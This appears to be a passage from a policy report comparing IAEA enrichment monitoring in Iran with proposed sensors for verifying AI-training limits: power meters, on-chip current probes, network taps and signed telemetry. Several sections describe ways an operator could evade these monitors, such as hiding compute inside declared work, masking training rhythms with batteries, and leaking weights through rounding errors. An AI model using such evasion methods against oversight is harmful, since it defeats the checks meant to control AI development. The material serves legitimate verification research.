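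This method failed at the Karaj centrifuge workshop. An incident there in June 2021 damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, and Iran did not allow replacement cameras until December. The agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between. Even if Iran had handed over every surviving recording, the record of its rotor tube and bellows production would have been incomplete.

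Less is known about the electronic seals. The Associated Press reported that the IAEA had placed about 2,000 tamper-proof seals in Iran under the deal and that they communicated electronically with inspectors. Probably only some of them did, since the agency's standard seal was still a metal cap. If inspectors cannot read an electronic seal's log, they can only examine the seal from the outside, so it loses its main advantage over a metal cap.

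The OLEM's readings were also becoming less important. The monitor was at the main Natanz plant (FEP), which kept producing uranium enriched up to 5%. Iran had begun enriching to 20% at Fordow (FFEP) in January 2021 and to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant (PFEP) that April, and neither plant had an enrichment monitor. Even if Iran had released all the OLEM's data, inspectors would have learned nothing from it about the material closest to weapons grade.

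### The removal of June 2022

On 8 June 2022, the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution expressing "profound concern" about unexplained uranium traces at three undeclared sites in Iran. In a letter dated the same day, Iran demanded the removal of the equipment on the grounds that the devices went beyond what its safeguards agreement required. The timing suggests that Iran was also retaliating.

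Inspectors removed the cameras, the OLEM and the heavy-water flow meter between 9 and 11 June. They took out the OLEM on 10 June, according to the IAEA. By agreement with Iran, the agency stored the equipment at the sites under its own seals. A passage in the agency's September report suggests that inspectors also removed the electronic seals, although that report's list of removed equipment omits them.

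Grossi responded that he was "gravely concerned". He reported that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings, but only if the recordings stayed under seal and the equipment was running again within three to four weeks. A longer gap would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures".

The IAEA didn't explain how it had arrived at the limit of three to four weeks. The limit is easiest to understand for centrifuges. Inspectors can't later find evidence that a centrifuge left an unmonitored workshop, so the number that could be missing grows every day.

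Iran's installation rate gives a rough idea of how many centrifuges could go unaccounted for. Between late August 2022 and late May 2023, the number of IR-2m cascades installed at the FEP rose from 6 to 21. At about 170 centrifuges per cascade, that is nearly ten centrifuges a day, although some may have come from storage. If Iran could build them at that rate, a four-week gap would leave about 270 unaccounted for, or one and a half cascades. A 12-week gap would leave about 800, or nearly five cascades.

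The difference matters because of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. In June 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges at a secret site would be enough to enrich this material quickly to weapons grade. On these figures, a 12-week gap would leave enough centrifuges unaccounted for to equip such a plant, but a four-week gap would not. This may not have been the agency's own reasoning.

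By 7 September 2022, more than 12 weeks had passed. To fill the gap in its records, the IAEA would have needed all of Iran's production records, wider access under the Additional Protocol, and a check that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even then, it expected "considerable challenges". In May 2023, the IAEA concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would have to establish a new baseline. It could not rule out that Iran had made far more of these than inspectors had observed.

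### What inspectors could still check

That list of losses does not include enriched uranium, because inspectors can still measure it later. Gas leaving a cascade collects in a cylinder, and inspectors can weigh and sample it weeks afterward. They can then determine its average enrichment level even if no instrument was measuring when it was produced.

Inspectors also kept regular access to all three enrichment plants, though no longer daily access on request. On 31 August 2022, for example, they established which cascades were running at the FEP and to what level they were enriching uranium. Inspectors could still attach ordinary seals. The stocks of uranium enriched to 20% and 60% at a fuel plant in Esfahan stayed under IAEA containment and surveillance.

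Inspectors had the most difficulty with gas still inside the plants. Since February 2021, they had been able to verify the FEP's product only after staff removed it from the process, so the IAEA's quarterly figures for the total stock became estimates. The error was probably small, because the IAEA reported in May 2023 that only a small proportion of the total depended on Iran's own figures. By May 2025, the IAEA had verified all of the most sensitive material Iran had declared, the UF6 enriched up to 60% (432.3 kg from Fordow and 235.5 kg from the PFEP).

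Inspectors therefore knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and how far it was enriched, but much less about how the plants operated between visits. This became a serious problem at Fordow in January 2023.

### The particles at Fordow

Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, in breach of the JCPOA. In November 2022 it began producing 60% uranium there, using two connected cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each. The IAEA responded by inspecting the plant more often.

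Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. Later that day, Iran changed how the two cascades were connected without informing the IAEA. Inspectors found the change on their next unannounced visit, five days later. The IAEA told Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement.

On 22 January, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where Fordow's operators sample their product. The IAEA (2023) reported that the samples contained particles with up to 83.7% uranium-235. Iran had declared nothing above 60%. Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*, credits Bloomberg with first reporting the finding, on 18 February.

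Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60% production in November or when staff replaced a feed cylinder. A spokesman for its nuclear programme called such particles a momentary side effect of aiming for 60%. Experts found such a large variation suspicious, according to Ynetnews' *Uranium particles enriched to near weapons-grade found in Iran, UN report confirms*. When Iran started 60% production at the PFEP in April 2021, samples showed a much smaller deviation, with enrichment of up to 63%, which Iran also attributed to fluctuations.

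On 26 February, inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting Fordow's 60% product since November. The uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60%. Iran also gave the IAEA operating data, which the agency compared with its own results. On 30 March, 67 days after taking the first samples, the agency told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. The agency had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%.

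The Institute for Science and International Security noted that the IAEA had used this double negative before when it had too little evidence to confirm a state's account. The agency also didn't report whether it had looked for falsified data. That caution is reasonable, because the agency had to rely partly on the operator's own records to explain the operator's actions.

### What a monitor could have added

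The particles could not show when the enrichment had risen or for how long. A speck of uranium might have settled at the sampling point in November or the day before the inspectors came. The cylinder gave some information about duration, but only if the gas had gone into it.

In the 12 weeks to 13 February, Fordow produced 19.2 kg of UF6 at 60%, or about 230 grams a day. An hour's production at 83.7% would be about 10 grams. Mixing this into the cylinder would raise the average enrichment by about 0.01 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A week's production at that enrichment would raise the average by about 2 points, which a laboratory should easily notice.

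A monitor on the product pipe could have provided much of the missing information. The table assumes that the monitor works like the OLEM, with ten-minute spectra and two-hour averages. It also assumes that the gas flows steadily and that the enrichment is exactly 60% before and after the rise.

| Time at 83.7% | Highest ten-minute reading | Highest two-hour average | Rise in the cylinder's average |
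|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 62.4% | 60.2% | Less than 0.001 points |
| 10 minutes | Up to 83.7% | 62.0% | 0.002 points |
| 1 hour | 83.7% | 71.9% | 0.01 points |
| 1 day | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.3 points |

If the rise had lasted an hour, inspectors would have seen it clearly and could have dated it. They could then have checked whether it coincided with the start of 60% production, a change of feed cylinder or, more worryingly, the undeclared reconnection of 16 January. A rise lasting a minute would have been hard to distinguish from noise, especially if the system kept only the two-hour averages. Environmental sampling is better at catching such brief events because it needs only a few particles to detect them.

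These are ideal readings, and the real ones would have been worse. To distinguish gas from deposits, the OLEM relies on enrichment staying constant while the pressure changes. But both may change at once when operators start up a cascade or replace a feed cylinder, the two occasions Iran named.

Low pressure would add to the difficulty. In the earlier example of a heavily coated pipe at 40 Torr, the gas supplied 25 counts a second and the deposit 10. At 4 Torr, the gas would supply only 2.5, while the deposit would still supply 10. Raising the enrichment from 60% to 83.7% would then increase the gas signal by about 40% but the total count by only 8%. The pressure in Fordow's product pipe isn't public, so it is hard to judge how serious this would have been.

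The monitor would also have had to be on the pipe that carried only the 60% product, because Fordow was producing 20% uranium in six other cascades. There, the output of two cascades could not have been masked by that of dozens of others, as it could at the FEP. But the monitor would probably not have revealed the reconnection itself, because the plant was making 60% uranium before and after it.

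Fast detection had also become much more important. By June 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in 12 days, down from about a year in 2016. A laboratory result that takes three weeks could arrive after Iran had finished. A monitor could help only if somebody saw its readings within a day or so, which meant sending the data out of the plant or having inspectors visit almost daily.

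### The monitors of 2023

In March 2023, Grossi went to Tehran and agreed a joint statement with Iran, which said that Iran would allow further monitoring "on a voluntary basis". In late April and early May, the IAEA installed an enrichment monitoring device (EMD) at Fordow and another at the PFEP, the two plants that were producing uranium enriched to 60%. Grossi told the board in June that the devices would help the agency detect changes in enrichment more rapidly (IAEA, 2023). At a press conference, he spoke of learning about "another oscillation" in "real-time".

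The EMDs had a different legal basis from the OLEM. The Institute for Science and International Security described the EMDs as part of safeguards, not of the JCPOA, while the IAEA counted them as progress under the joint statement. These descriptions are compatible because the joint statement was based on the safeguards agreement. Iran could not object to the EMDs on the grounds that they were left over from the nuclear deal, but it had still let them in voluntarily.

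The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2023) gives the clearest account of how the devices performed. The agency had evaluated data from them and confirmed their "general good functioning", but they were not yet in routine service. Commissioning them required technical adjustments and changes to operating procedures, which the agency was still discussing with Iran and did not specify.

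This account also shows that the IAEA had seen at least some of the EMDs' data. Iran allowed less access to data from the cameras that the agency installed at centrifuge workshops in Esfahan the same spring. Inspectors could service the cameras but not watch the recordings, which were stored under both IAEA and Iranian seals, so neither side could open the store without the other finding out. The IAEA then proposed, as a compromise, that inspectors make a few consistency checks on the stored data during each service visit, but Iran called this "not acceptable".

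Later reports give little information about the EMDs. In its November 2023 and February 2024 reports on the joint statement, the IAEA repeated that Iran had allowed it to install monitoring equipment at two enrichment plants, but did not say that the equipment had entered service. In May 2024, it reported that there had been no progress on the joint statement for a year.

Iran again blamed sanctions for the lack of progress. Mohammad Eslami, by then the head of its atomic energy organisation, told Grossi in September 2023 that he expected little to happen while sanctions remained in place. Grossi replied that both sides had agreed to the statement and that Iran should carry it out in good faith.

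That month, Iran also withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. Eslami reportedly said they came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors". The IAEA accepted that Iran had a formal right to reject inspectors, but called it "extreme and unjustified" to do so over their governments' statements. It warned that losing them would do particular harm at the enrichment plants, where the unfinished monitors were.

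Fordow's output grew sharply in December 2024, when Iran began feeding the two IR-6 cascades with 20% uranium instead of 5%. The plant could then produce more than 34 kg of 60% uranium a month, so one day of undeclared higher enrichment could involve about a kilogram. Iran agreed to more monitoring there, according to AFP's *IAEA says Iran agrees to more monitoring at Fordo enrichment plant* (2024), but the added monitoring may have been only more inspections.

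The IAEA's last report on the JCPOA before the attacks of June 2025 does not mention the EMDs, which is unsurprising because they were not JCPOA equipment. To verify how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60%, the agency relied on cylinders that staff had detached from the process. It would have needed the cylinders even with perfect monitors, since an enrichment reading doesn't measure quantity. So it remains unclear whether the EMDs ever entered routine service, whether the agency kept receiving their data, or whether they were still running in June 2025.

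| Date | Iran's stock of 60% uranium | Enrichment monitors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2.4 kg | OLEM running at the FEP, with its data withheld |
| August 2022 | 55.6 kg | None |
| May 2023 | 114.1 kg | EMDs newly installed at Fordow and the PFEP |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg | EMDs' status unclear |

Over these four years, inspectors tracked the growing stock through visits, scales and samples. Monitors could have given earlier warning of a move to 90%, but inspectors did not need them to establish that Iran was accumulating 60% uranium, which it openly declared.

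### The attacks of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June. Inspectors had last visited the FEP on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the PFEP on 11 June. According to the IAEA, they had verified the stock of 60% enriched uranium a few days before the bombing. The agency stopped field verification and withdrew all inspectors by the end of June for their safety.

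The IAEA had to assess the damage from satellite images. It expected very significant damage at Fordow and saw signs of direct hits on the underground enrichment halls at Natanz. The attacks destroyed the above-ground part of the PFEP, the smaller of Iran's two sources of 60% uranium. If the EMD was still on a pipe there, they almost certainly destroyed it too. It is harder to guess what happened to the one at Fordow.

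The OLEM may also be gone. Inspectors left it in storage at the FEP in 2022, but the agency did not publish which room. Its sealed readings from February 2021 to June 2022 were somewhere in Iran, unless Iran had already deleted them.

On 2 July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The agency called the suspension "deeply regrettable". On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister had written that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and equipment. Grossi answered that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded site, and repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

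By September 2025, the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium itself, which it had tracked even after the OLEM was removed. It could no longer establish where the uranium was or measure the stock as accurately as before. An enrichment monitor would not have helped much, because the uranium was already in cylinders that Iran could move.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In late 2026, inspectors still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants, so they could not check whether any of the monitors had survived, or whether the seals on the OLEM and its unread data were intact.

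## What could an always-on sensor measure in an AI data center?

AI has no counterpart to the JCPOA, so what sensors would need to measure depends on what governments might one day agree to. Most proposals concern large training runs, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A run can take months. The same chips can then serve the model, which means running it to answer users.

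*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on two violations: data centers above an agreed size, and training runs above an agreed amount of computation. Computation is usually measured in operations, such as additions and multiplications. A verifier at a known data center would therefore want to know how many chips it has, how much computation they do, and whether they are being used for a large training run.

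Sensors inside known data centers can't find secret ones, just as the monitor at Natanz couldn't have found secret enrichment plants. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden data centers as a separate problem. A limit on training runs may also miss some dangers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better algorithms to let developers build dangerous models with less computation, and expect much of the danger to come from what developers do with a model after its main training run.

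### Power and heat meters

A power meter measures the current and voltage on a supply cable, multiplies them to get the power, and adds up the power over time to get the energy. Every operation uses energy, so the total gives a rough idea of how much computation took place.

Suppose a site's chips draw 10 megawatts for 90 days:

10,000,000 watts × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10¹³ joules

If the chips can do 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule when fully busy, that is enough energy for about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Real workloads fall well short of this because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁵.

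7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule is realistic for the A100, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), an A100 multiplied large tables of 16-bit numbers, which is most of what AI chips do. Each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, so the chip did 4.6 to 9.1 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The energy varies because a chip uses less when fewer of its transistors switch, for example when it multiplies zeros. The number format matters much more, and the 32-bit operations that used the most energy took 25 times as much as the 8-bit operations that used the least.

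| Assumptions for a site with A100s | Operations in 90 days at 10 MW |
|---|---|
| 7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, 40% utilization | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Measured 16-bit range, 40% utilization | 1.4–2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Measured 16-bit range, 30–50% utilization | 1.1–3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Any measured format, 40% utilization | 0.16–4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Cheapest 16-bit operations, 100% utilization | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last row is the most useful to a verifier because it gives an upper limit on the number of operations the site could have performed. The United States temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In 16-bit arithmetic, this site could not have reached that level in 90 days, even if the operator got a quarter more operations by lowering the chips' voltage. But newer chips do more operations per joule. With chips twice as efficient, the upper limit would be 1.4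 × 10²⁶, and the meter could no longer rule out such a run. A verifier therefore has to know which chips are on the site as well as how much power they draw.

A heat meter would measure almost the same thing as a power meter, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. It would record the flow of cooling water and how much the water warms up. Removing 10 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 240 litres a second. The main benefit would be an independent check on the power meter, because an operator who ran a cable around that meter would still have to get rid of the heat.

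Neither meter can distinguish training from serving. A total of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days could come from one large training run, a hundred smaller ones, or answering users' questions, and the energy use would be the same.

### How much work could an operator hide?

A meter could still be useful if it showed that an operator had done the declared work and nothing else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined how an operator might evade this check. The operator declares a workload whose energy use the verifier knows only within a range. It then runs that workload with as little energy as possible, for example on data with many zeros, and does hidden work with the energy it saves. Total energy use remains consistent with the declaration.

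They calculated that if a verifier could confirm the declared number format but otherwise had only the meter, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measured capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work could use 8-bit operations, which run up to twice as fast. This worst case assumes that everything favours the operator at once. In a test on an A100, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity behind declared work that used about 0.22. If the whole 10-megawatt site behaved like that chip, the hidden work would come to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as the first estimate of the site's total work.

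More information would narrow the gap:

- **Re-running the declared work.** If the verifier repeats the work on its own chips and measures the energy, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. This requires knowing the operator's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet confirm. Without it, the figure stays at about 1.
- **Assuming that the hidden work is useful.** Multiplying zeros is cheap but pointless. If the hidden work costs as much per operation as running part of a real language model, the worst case is 0.071.
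- **Assuming that the chip is warmed up and loaded.** A busy chip has a higher background consumption than a cold one, which leaves less energy unexplained. The worst case is then 0.059.

The last two are assumptions about the cheat, and no meter can confirm them. Wasil and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024, expecting that a verifier could reasonably estimate a site's computation from its energy use. That is roughly right for an honest operator, but the measurements on the A100 suggest that energy alone is weak evidence when the operator is dishonest.

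### The rhythm of training

A data center's pattern of power use over time contains more information than its total use. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips repeat a cycle that takes about a second. Each chip processes some data, then the chips exchange results and update the model's parameters. They draw more power while processing data than while exchanging results.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a whole site's power supply could detect this rhythm. Their software tracks the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, using a method developed for sonar. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would cancel out the high and low phases of a one-second cycle.

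When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day. For longer monitoring, combining evidence from many periods reduced false alarms to roughly one per thousand days.

Only one of eight disguises worked well. In it, the operator varies the amount of work in each training step so that no steady rhythm remains. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the software detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment, it also nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard.

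These results come from simulated power data, and the simulation left out an important countermeasure. A large battery between the meter and the chips could charge when the chips draw less power and discharge when they draw more, so the meter would record a constant load. The battery would not slow training, and a data center might install one anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

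The software can also misclassify other regular activity, such as processing a large batch of documents, as training. Detecting a training run doesn't show how large it is. If an agreement allowed small training runs and banned large ones, the verifier would have to measure energy as well as rhythm, and energy measurements have the weaknesses described above.

### A probe on every chip

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of an H200, a more recent NVIDIA chip. The coil senses the current's magnetic field, so nobody has to cut the cables. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples at ten million readings a second while the chip trained or served 17 AI models or did something else, such as running non-AI programs or idling.

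Their software sorted the samples into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the current briefly drops when the chip updates the model's parameters. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does.

The researchers then disguised training as serving in four ways, each of which reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. In the fourth, the chip updated only a small set of added parameters, with long stretches of serving between updates, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect specifically the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. The fourth disguise matters because it resembles reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, in which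 a model generates many answers between updates.

Software can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this with a similar probe on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The permitted work was reading users' prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within periods of serving. The software detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

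It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, because the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. Since a large training run needs thousands of chips, a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, though nobody seems to have tested this yet.

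The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed the best-hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms, so nothing revealed the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and repeat them whenever the operator added a new kind of work. Calibrating the enrichment monitor was easier because a laboratory could independently confirm the enrichment of the reference gas.

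An alarm would show only that a chip had done something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation. His model had only 168 million parameters, and both studies used a single chip.

### Monitoring the links between chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, which are the changes each chip computes for the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing large training runs by limiting this exchange. A site would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. The slow links could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but they couldn't carry gradients fast enough for a large training run.

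For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If each of the pod's 128 chips generates 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes per token, the pod produces only about 1 megabyte a second. A link limited to that speed would take more than two days to carry one set of gradients, and a training run needs many thousands of them. The limit might have to be higher in practice, because AI services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A link fast enough for that could carry a set of gradients in about an hour.

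Limiting network bandwidth is one of the more practical ideas because it requires only small changes to existing network equipment and no access to the operator's code. Inspectors could use cameras and seals to check that nobody had added faster cables. But developers are finding ways to train models with less communication, and a limit suitable for text could be too strict for images and video.

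A network tap, by contrast, records what passes through a link. Baker and colleagues propose taps between chips, whose data a verifier could compare with the declared workload, but the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. A more detailed design covers only the links between a data center and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would work as follows:

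1. It replaces the parts of each data packet's header that the operator could use for secret messages. The replacements are random numbers that neither side can choose alone. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing reveals as little as possible.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents.
3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.
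4. The operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must provide the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results.

The verifier doesn't have to check every record. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Step 4 works best if the repeated computation gives exactly the same result. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result can change slightly with the order of the additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common software for serving models still gives results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together are the same, except in a few routines for compressed models. For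 one small model, Cankaya also used an ordinary processor to reproduce the results of several NVIDIA chips.

Exact results matter because an operator could otherwise hide data in what look like rounding errors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could leak about 0.1 bits per token this way. For a site with 200,000 chips, that is up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

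The device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Even a perfect device would only make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building. The operator could still train the model and use it inside.

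### Reports signed by the chips

AI chips already measure their own power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second from nine types of NVIDIA chip, in 1,404 test runs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was above 99% for undisguised runs on types of chip it had not learned from. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the runs were disguised by someone who had studied how the software worked.

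On-chip sensors offer broader evidence than any external probe yet can, and every chip already has them. But the operator controls the software that reads them, so it could invent readings or replay old ones. A digital signature would help only if the chip created it. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. First, the operator must be unable to change a reading before the chip signs it. Second, the signing key must be in the hardware, and each message must include a fresh random number so that the operator can't reuse an old message. Third, the chip must confirm at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

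Current chips don't meet these requirements. One workaround is to put a secure processor next to an AI chip, with both inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test this in less than two years. They suggested that building the same protection into the chips themselves might take three to five years. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues still wrote that tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software "do not yet exist".

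A secure key would also let a chip prove roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a message, and it signs a reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible, with two to four years of development, if nobody can extract the key.

### Counting chips, then cameras and seals

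The number of chips is the easiest of the three quantities to verify. Inspectors could count the chips and check their identification numbers, then rely on cameras and seals, as the IAEA did with the centrifuges in Hall B. Scher and Thiergart rate counting as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data center as highly feasible with less than two years of development.

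Racks of chips need more maintenance than stored centrifuges. Meta had about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training a large model, a rate that Cankaya and colleagues use as a guide. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day. If staff had to open a rack each time, inspectors could compare an electronic seal's log with the repair records.

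Cameras and seals reveal almost nothing about the workload, because a chip in a sealed rack looks the same on camera whether it is training a model or serving one.

### Does anything come as close as an enrichment reading?

The rule at Natanz limited the percentage of enrichment, and the OLEM measured that percentage directly. For AI, how well a sensor's measurement matches the rule depends on what the rule limits.

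| Sensor | What it measures | What remains unclear | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat meters | Total energy | The purpose of the work, and its amount if the operator cheats | Meters exist, but the conversion to operations has been measured on only one type of chip |
| Fast power meter for a site | The rhythm of training | The size of the run, and whether other regular work caused the rhythm | Simulation |
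| Current probe | The activity of one chip | Whether undeclared work is training | Tests on single chips |
| Slow links between pods | Nothing, but they limit cooperation | Training that needs little communication | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Tap at the site's edge | Data going in and out | Work whose results stay inside | Design and software simulation |
| Signed chip readings | The activity of each chip | Well-disguised training | Readings exist, but not the protection |
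| Counts, cameras and seals | The number and location of chips | What the chips do | One to two years, by a 2024 estimate |

A limit on the number of chips would come closest to the limits in the JCPOA. Inspectors could check it against physical objects, as they could with the JCPOA's limit of 5,060 centrifuges, and it would indirectly limit computation, as the centrifuge limit restricted enrichment. But it would apply equally to harmless work, and governments would have to adjust it as chips improved.

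A limit on training has no such physical counterpart. The operator can't change the 186 keV gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, so faking a reading means tampering with something around the gas, such as the pressure gauge. But the current in a chip depends on the program, which the operator can rewrite to disguise training. An enrichment monitor that is 1% off also still gives nearly the right reading, whereas classification software with 97% accuracy gives a completely wrong result 3% of the time. Its accuracy may be much lower for a disguise that nobody has tested.

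Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much computation per token as serving the same model, because the chip also has to work out how to change the parameters. A verifier who knew both a site's energy use and the number of tokens it had processed could calculate the energy per token, a ratio a little like the enrichment level. An unexpectedly high value would suggest that the chips were also doing other work. But the normal value depends on the model, the chip and the length of users' questions, so the verifier would have to establish it separately for each kind of work.

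Baker and colleagues develop a more general version, which they call compute accounting. The operator declares all its workloads, the verifier re-runs a sample to check them, and power meters or other sensors show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done. This is closer to the IAEA's ordinary accounting for nuclear material than to the OLEM. It would also need secure computers that both sides trust, which Baker and colleagues list as still to be built.

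Nuclear accounting has an advantage here because inspectors can remeasure uranium later. If a power meter failed for a week, nobody could measure afterward the electricity the chips had used.

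## Which conditions of the Iranian system would an AI agreement have to reproduce?

A sensor that reliably recognises a large training run would not be enough on its own. The enrichment monitor at Natanz was informative because the IAEA controlled it and the limit it checked kept the same meaning for years. Inspectors also had other ways to look for uranium elsewhere, and other governments were ready to react.

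*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Both countries could keep developing AI. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

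Daley thinks both countries would want a monitoring agreement only if neither expected a small lead in AI to become permanent. A country that did expect that would have good reason to hide its progress, and sensors would not remove that reason.

### Who would build and certify the sensor?

In Iran, the IAEA owned, sealed and serviced the enrichment monitor, although the pressure reading could come from the operator's gauge. Inspectors at AI data centers would rely more heavily on equipment they don't control, because the most detailed readings come from the chips. Those chips may have been designed by a US company, made by a Taiwanese one and installed by a Chinese one.

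China might suspect that a monitoring feature in a US-designed chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for spies or saboteurs, and the United States might suspect that Chinese-designed chips under-reported their work. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with on-chip monitoring. As an alternative, they describe attaching external devices that both sides have vetted. They also want a way to scan finished hardware to check that it matches its published design.

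Each side could pick devices at random from a batch, take them apart and scan them. If someone had altered 1% of the batch, 300 picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered device. But if only one device in 10,000 were altered, the chance would be 3%, so the system would have to tolerate a few altered devices.

Simple sensors may not need shared certification, because the two countries could each clamp their own probe around the same cable and compare readings. Interpreting the readings is harder, because re-running declared work takes computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since inspectors inside a data center can count chips and trace cables themselves.

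Servicing one probe per chip would take a lot of people. A single site with 10,000 chips would have about 60 times as many devices as the 162 unattended monitoring systems the IAEA had worldwide in 2019. One power meter for the whole site would be far easier to own and service, but it would reveal less.

### Releasing an answer instead of the data

Iran protected its centrifuge secrets by limiting what the instruments measured and keeping the data on site. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, because a rival that copies a model's weights (its parameters) has the model, while one that learns how a cascade performs still has to build it. Monitoring records could also include users' private conversations.

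Most proposals therefore keep the raw data inside the building and release only a conclusion. A typical arrangement would work like this:

1. A sealed computer at the data center collects the sensor readings and the operator's records.
2. It runs only analysis software that both governments have examined.
3. It sends out the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
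4. The raw data stay on site under both sides' seals in case of a dispute.

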